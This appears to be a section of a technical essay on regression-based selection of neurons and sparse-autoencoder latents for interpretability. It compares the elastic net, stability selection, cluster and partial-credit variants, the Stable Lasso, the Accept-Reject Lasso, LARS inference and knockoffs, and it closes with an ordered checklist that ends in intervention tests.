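An intervention can test whether a unit affects behaviour, but a language model has far too many units and combinations of units to test them all. Researchers therefore still use regression on recorded activations to choose which units to examine. Several statistical remedies for correlated predictors can reduce selection error, instability or both, but none reduces causal error, because they all use only recorded activations.

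### Elastic net

Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic net for their probe, and with this method strongly correlated predictors tend to enter or stay out of the model together. Zou and Hastie (2005) call this a "grouping effect" in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*.

The refusal neuron and its near-copy show how this works. In some samples, chance reverses their correlations with the refusal score, 0.600 and 0.594. With a weight of 0.1 on both the absolute and the squared penalty, the coefficients are:

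| | Refusal neuron | Near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, true correlations | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lasso, correlations reversed | 0 | 0.50 |
| Elastic net, true correlations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Elastic net, correlations reversed | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The lasso's selection changes completely, while the elastic net's hardly changes. The elastic net is therefore more stable, and it no longer risks dropping the refusal neuron. But it still makes a selection error, because it now includes the near-copy every time, even though the near-copy's coefficient should be zero.

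The list can also become very long. Zou and Hastie report that the elastic net is about as sparse as the lasso, but its sparsity depends on the data and the penalties. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Accept-Reject Lasso*, simulated 1,000 predictors, of which 300 affected the response. With penalties chosen by cross-validation, the elastic net kept an average of 959.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, address instability by running a selection method such as the lasso on many random subsamples of the data, usually half the rows each time. They keep the predictors that the method selects in more than a set share of the subsamples, such as 80 percent.

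Stability selection comes with a bound on false discoveries. If the lasso selects 50 of 4,096 latents in each subsample, a latent's average chance of selection is 1.2 percent. If the final list keeps only latents selected in at least 80 percent of subsamples, it will contain on average at most about one latent whose own chance of selection is 1.2 percent or less. The bound doesn't cover the decoy that blends two causes, because the lasso selects it in essentially every large subsample. Stability selection with the ordinary lasso would therefore report the decoy as highly stable.

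Meinshausen and Bühlmann also propose a randomised lasso, which gives each predictor a randomly chosen penalty and can remove some decoys. They prove that stability selection with this version can find the right predictors, given enough data, even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the decoy example, suppose each predictor has a 50 percent chance of having its penalty doubled in each round. The lasso can leave the decoy out if the decoy's penalty is more than 0.636 times the sum of the two causes' penalties. This happens when the decoy's penalty is doubled and at least one cause's is not, which is three of the eight possible combinations. With a weak enough overall penalty and unlimited data, the lasso selects both causes in every round but the decoy in only 62.5 percent of rounds, so a selection threshold of 80 percent removes the decoy.

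This doesn't help with near-copies, because a round that penalises the cause more than its copy will tend to select the copy. It may also work poorly in small samples. Nouraie and colleagues found that drawing new random penalties for each subsample performed very badly in their simulations, which had only 100 rows.

### Split votes

Stability selection can leave out both of two interchangeable units. If the units predict equally well and the lasso picks one at random in each subsample, it picks each about half the time. Both fall below the 80 percent threshold, so the final list contains neither, even though the lasso picked one of them in every subsample.

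A true cause can lose this way even when it has a slight advantage over its near-copy. With 200 prompts, each subsample has 100. The refusal neuron beats its near-copy in roughly 70 percent of samples that size, so on average it would get about 70 percent of the votes and the near-copy 30 percent, and stability selection would drop both.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, give what they believe is the first proof of this effect for the lasso. In their setting, the response depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on an observed one. The analyst has two equally accurate proxies for the hidden variable. As the sample grows and the proxies become more accurate, the first two predictors on the lasso path are almost always one proxy and the weaker observed variable. Each proxy's share of the votes tends to 1/2, while the weaker variable's tends to 1.

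The proof covers only a narrow range of strengths for the hidden variable, but a simulation shows the same pattern in a more ordinary case. The simulation had 200 rows and 100 predictors, including ten proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden variable. Stability selection ranked the proxies below many of the ten weaker predictors, even though any one proxy would have been the best single predictor.

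Faletto and Bien's remedy is to give a cluster of similar predictors a vote whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. The refusal neuron and its near-copy then share a score near 100 percent, and the same bound on false discoveries applies to clusters.

The analyst must first define the clusters, from prior knowledge or from the correlations. The decoy has a correlation of 0.64 with each of its two causes, so an analyst who links all units with correlations above 0.6 would put the decoy and both causes in one cluster. The report would then not show that there are two independent causes.

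For prediction, Faletto and Bien suggest replacing each cluster with an average of its members, with more weight on those the lasso selects more often. This makes sense when every member is a noisy measurement of the same hidden quantity. But the refusal neuron is itself the cause, so averaging it with the near-copy only adds noise. For an explanation, it is better to report the cluster's members as a list of candidates. That list is stable, and it avoids a selection error within the cluster because it doesn't single out one member as responsible.

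### Several lists instead of one

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, avoid fixed clusters by comparing what sets of predictors can express. Two sets are similar if weighted sums of one set come close to weighted sums of the other. Let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices that project the data onto the two sets. The similarity is

τ = trace(P₁P₂)

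For two single predictors, this is their squared correlation. For two sets of uncorrelated predictors, it is the number of predictors they share.

Their example compares two models that use genes from a breast cancer study. One uses H3F3A and IL1RN, and the other uses EIF5B and IAPP. The models share no genes, but their first genes have a correlation of 0.974 and their second genes have one of 0.994. If the two pairs are otherwise uncorrelated, the similarity is 1.94 out of a possible 2. An overlap score that only counts shared members, like the one in the hallucination-neuron study, would be 0.

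Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to stability selection. A predictor gets partial credit in a subsample if the selected set can nearly reproduce it. If two units have a correlation of 0.99, selecting one gives the other a credit of 0.98, so each loses little credit when the selections are split between them. The method then returns several stable models, such as all four ways of taking one gene from each of two pairs.

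On one synthetic data set, with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection selected no predictors and had a test error of 17.38. The cluster version selected eight, with an error of 9.20, and the new method selected 12, with an error of 0.32. The example was built to show the problem, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

Partial credit can mislead when the aim is to find causes. In the decoy example, the two true causes together account for 81 percent of the decoy's variance, so the decoy would score 0.81, above the threshold, even if the lasso selected only the true causes in every subsample. The score measures whether a unit carries stable predictive information, and the decoy does.

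### The Stable Lasso

Nouraie and colleagues' Stable Lasso takes the opposite approach and aims for one consistent choice from each correlated group. It first ranks the predictors with a method related to ridge regression that takes their correlations into account. The predictor with rank r then gets the lasso penalty multiplied by

w = 1 − 1/r

The top-ranked predictor has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty, and the tenth has 90 percent of it. Small differences in a subsample between near-identical predictors then matter less, because one of them already has a smaller penalty.

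In the grouped simulation described earlier, the Stable Lasso's median stability was 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. It also identified the relevant predictors more accurately than the plain lasso at every voting threshold. It was still more accurate with the correlations lowered to between 0.4 and 0.8.

One test on real data involved predicting the level of an enzyme from the activity of 22,575 genes in 60 mice. The plain lasso's stability never exceeded 0.054, while the Stable Lasso's reached 0.85. The Stable Lasso selected one gene in 100 percent of subsamples and another in 88 percent, and earlier studies had reported both.

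The figure of 0.85 probably overstates how well the result would replicate. The researchers ranked the genes once, on all 60 mice, and used the same ranks in every subsample. The top-ranked gene has no penalty, so it always gets a nonzero coefficient and appears in 100 percent of subsamples. Another 60 mice could produce a different ranking. A fairer test would repeat the ranking within each subsample.

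Fixed penalties can also stabilise a wrong choice, as with the lasso variant that was consistent but inaccurate in the same simulations. The method therefore reduces instability, but reduces selection error only if the initial ranking is good. The simulations are better evidence for the ranking than the stability scores are, because the right answer is known in the simulations.

### The Accept-Reject Lasso

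Liu and Zhang try to distinguish predictors that are interchangeable everywhere from those that are correlated only because the data mix different kinds of cases. For example, a latent for legal terms and a latent for long sentences might be strongly correlated in a mixture of contracts and chat messages, but unrelated within either kind of text.

The Accept-Reject Lasso runs the lasso on all the data and groups predictors whose correlations with each other exceed a threshold, usually 0.8. It then divides the rows into clusters of similar cases and runs the lasso in each. If the lasso selects two or more predictors from the same group together in enough clusters, the method adds them to the predictors selected in the first run.

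In the simulation with 1,000 predictors, 100 of the 300 relevant ones were in groups with true correlations of 0.95, and another 100 were in groups whose correlation came only from shifts between cases. With 1,000 rows and moderate noise, the method raised the lasso's F1 from 0.354 to 0.495. It found twice as many of the predictors the researchers wanted, but the share of its selections they counted as correct fell from 58 to 48 percent.

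This scoring suits prediction better than explanation. Liu and Zhang counted one predictor from each truly correlated group as correct and any others from that group as errors, even though every member affected the response. An analyst looking for a mechanism would want to know about every predictor in the group.

The results on real data are weak evidence. On house prices, the method added five predictors to the lasso's 54 and lowered the error from 0.3575 to 0.3571. On a breast cancer data set, adding the method to the elastic net raised accuracy from 98.25 to 98.83 percent, or one more correct case out of 171. The paper also describes refitting the models on the test data, so these figures may not measure prediction on new cases.

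The method can recover useful predictors that the lasso omits, but it never removes one that the lasso selected. Any decoy or near-copy that the lasso selected therefore stays in the selection.

### Inference for least-angle regression

A researcher who uses LARS may want to know how much of its path is due to noise. Gregory and Nordman define a "population path", the path LARS would take if the response had no noise, and the path from real data is an estimate of it. The population path has its own order of predictors and its own largest current correlation at each step, and it ends when that correlation reaches zero.

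Their stopping rule decides where the population path probably ends. Let Eₖ be the squared error of a least-squares fit on the first k predictors that LARS selects, Eₚ the squared error with all p predictors, and σ² the estimated noise variance. Their test statistic is equivalent to

(Eₖ − Eₚ) / σ²

If the remaining predictors explain nothing, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values. LARS continues while the statistic is above a threshold that it would exceed by chance in about one of n data sets, where n is the number of rows.

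On the diabetes data, the statistic after four predictors is 23.5, above the threshold of 20.5, so LARS continues. After the fifth it is 8.2, below the threshold of 18.6, so LARS stops. The five selected predictors are body mass index, S5, blood pressure, S3 and sex. The usual stopping rule selected seven predictors in Weisberg's test.

Gregory and Nordman also give confidence intervals, using a modified bootstrap. A standard residual bootstrap creates artificial responses by adding resampled residuals to the least-squares fit on all predictors. That fit almost never gives a coefficient of exactly zero, so the artificial population path includes every predictor even when the real one ends early, and the intervals can be wrong. The modified version instead uses a fit on only the predictors that enter before the estimated stopping point. Gregory and Nordman prove that this works in large samples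 under their assumptions.

The intervals depend on stopping the selection at the right step. In the five-predictor fit, S3's coefficient is −13.8, with an entirely negative interval from −27.7 to −8.0, but in the full fit on all ten predictors the coefficient is positive.

In simulations with 20 to 100 predictors, the rule rarely selected too many predictors but often stopped too soon. With 200 rows, 100 predictors and six relevant ones, it stopped early in 71 percent of data sets. The 95 percent intervals for the coefficients at the final step still contained the true values 91 to 95 percent of the time, because the missed steps were usually small. Intervals for coefficients along the whole path were less reliable, containing the true values only 67 to 85 percent of the time when the simulations allowed near-ties between predictors.

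Exact ties are worse, because when two predictors join the population path together, LARS on real data must still add them one at a time, and their order can remain random however large the sample is. In one example with neighbouring correlations of 0.9, the largest current correlation at the third step did not converge to any value from the population path as the sample grew. The theory therefore excludes ties. But x₁ and x₂ tie exactly in the decoy example, and near-copies often produce near-ties.

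The simulations did not test how the method handles decoys, because they discarded every data set in which a predictor with a true coefficient of zero entered the population path. When a decoy blends two causes, the population path starts with the decoy, so a significant first step would correctly describe the path. The coefficients at the final step would be a better guide for the analyst, because the decoy's true value there is zero.

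The largest obstacle to applying the theory in interpretability is the number of predictors. The theory assumes fewer predictors than rows, but the hallucination probe for Gemma had 348,160 candidate neurons and at most a few thousand questions. An analyst could use one set of prompts to shorten the list of neurons and apply the theory to a second set, but the intervals would describe only the neurons kept in the first step.

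### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Knockoffs address selection error more directly. A knockoff is an artificial version of a predictor that the analyst creates without using the response. It must relate to the other predictors as the original does, so that swapping the two would not change the predictors' joint distribution. An irrelevant predictor should then be equally likely to do better or worse than its knockoff.

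The analyst fits one model to all the originals and knockoffs and computes, for each predictor,

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the knockoff|

Large negative values must be due to chance, so they indicate how many large positive values are due to chance too. The analyst selects every predictor with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

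If the assumptions hold, this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant predictors among those selected, at or below q.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active latents and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to them and their knockoffs. With q set to 10 percent, the procedure selected 129 latents, so at most 11 latents can have had negative values that large. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry genuine information about sentiment and the rest do not.

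The method improves on picking latents by correlation alone because it accounts for how many latents the researcher searched. But the test does not fully justify calling a selection "real".

The test checks whether a latent helps to predict the label once the other 511 latents are known. A latent can pass without containing any information about sentiment, like the unit in the earlier example that only cancelled the effect of text length. It can also pass as a proxy for one of the 32,256 latents that Enkhbayar left out. Because the response is a human label, the test can't show that the model uses the latent. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the task doesn't imply causal importance.

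Failing the test also doesn't show that a latent is noise. If two latents are exact copies and both track sentiment perfectly, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the test would treat both as irrelevant. The claim that three quarters of the latents carry no relevant signal therefore doesn't follow.

The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar builds them as if the latents were normally distributed, but SAE latents are never negative and are often zero. One of the top selected latents is active on only 5.2 percent of sentences. A normal distribution with that latent's mean and variance would be negative at least 40 percent of the time. The model might then distinguish originals from knockoffs for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the true false discovery rate could be above 10 percent. Enkhbayar doesn't report a test for this, such as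 generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting how many other latents the procedure selects.

Latents that are near-copies of each other make the test less powerful. The construction uses a single number s to set how much every knockoff may differ from its original, and s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the latents' covariance matrix. For latents with variance 1, a pair with a correlation of 0.99 limits s to 0.02. Every knockoff then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, even if that original resembles no other latent. The regression can hardly distinguish originals from knockoffs, so it may miss many relevant latents. The paper doesn't report how similar its knockoffs were to their originals, so we can't tell how many of the 383 rejections have this cause.

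Two of the supporting figures add little. Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rejected ones, but a large gap is expected because the latents were selected by W. The classifier's 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. The analysis also used one random seed, and new random knockoffs could produce a different list.

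### An order for the checks

The statistical checks are worth doing first because they take little compute and limit the number of interventions. Enkhbayar notes that testing hundreds of latents by intervention has its own multiple-testing problem. With 512 latents that do nothing, a 5 percent significance level would produce about 26 false positives.

1. **Inspect the correlations.** For each selected unit, find the most similar units in the whole recording, including those the method rejected. Then regress each selected unit on the other candidates, which can expose a decoy that has no single close partner.
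2. **Resample.** Repeat the whole procedure, including any ranking or screening, on about 100 random halves of the prompts. For SAE latents, retrain the SAE with several seeds if possible, since resampling prompts reveals nothing about the stability of the dictionary.
3. **Report clusters.** Give the share of subsamples in which the method selected any member of each cluster, and the share for each member. For the refusal neuron and its near-copy, this might be 100 percent for the pair, 70 for one and 30 for the other.
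4. **Compare penalties.** Fit the lasso and the elastic net, then fit ordinary least squares to the shortlisted units on new prompts. If the methods disagree only about members of one cluster, the cause is probably a near-copy. If a unit's coefficient falls to about zero in the least-squares fit, it may be a decoy. With a shortlist much smaller than the number of new prompts, knockoffs or Gregory and Nordman's intervals can provide a more formal test.
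5. **Intervene on the selected units and their partners.** Remove the selected unit, then its closest partner, then both, on prompts that played no part in the selection. Random neurons, as in the hallucination study, are too easy a comparison.

The last step has four simple outcomes:

| Remove the selected unit | Remove its partner | Remove both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour changes | no change | behaviour changes | the selected unit contributes and its partner does not |
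| no change | behaviour changes | behaviour changes | the method selected a stand-in |
| no change | no change | behaviour changes | each unit can replace the other |
| no change | no change | no change | neither contributes, or a third unit can replace both |

The fifth step is necessary because a unit like the rude-words neuron can pass the first four. If the analyst didn't record the refusal neuron's layer, only an intervention would reveal the causal error.
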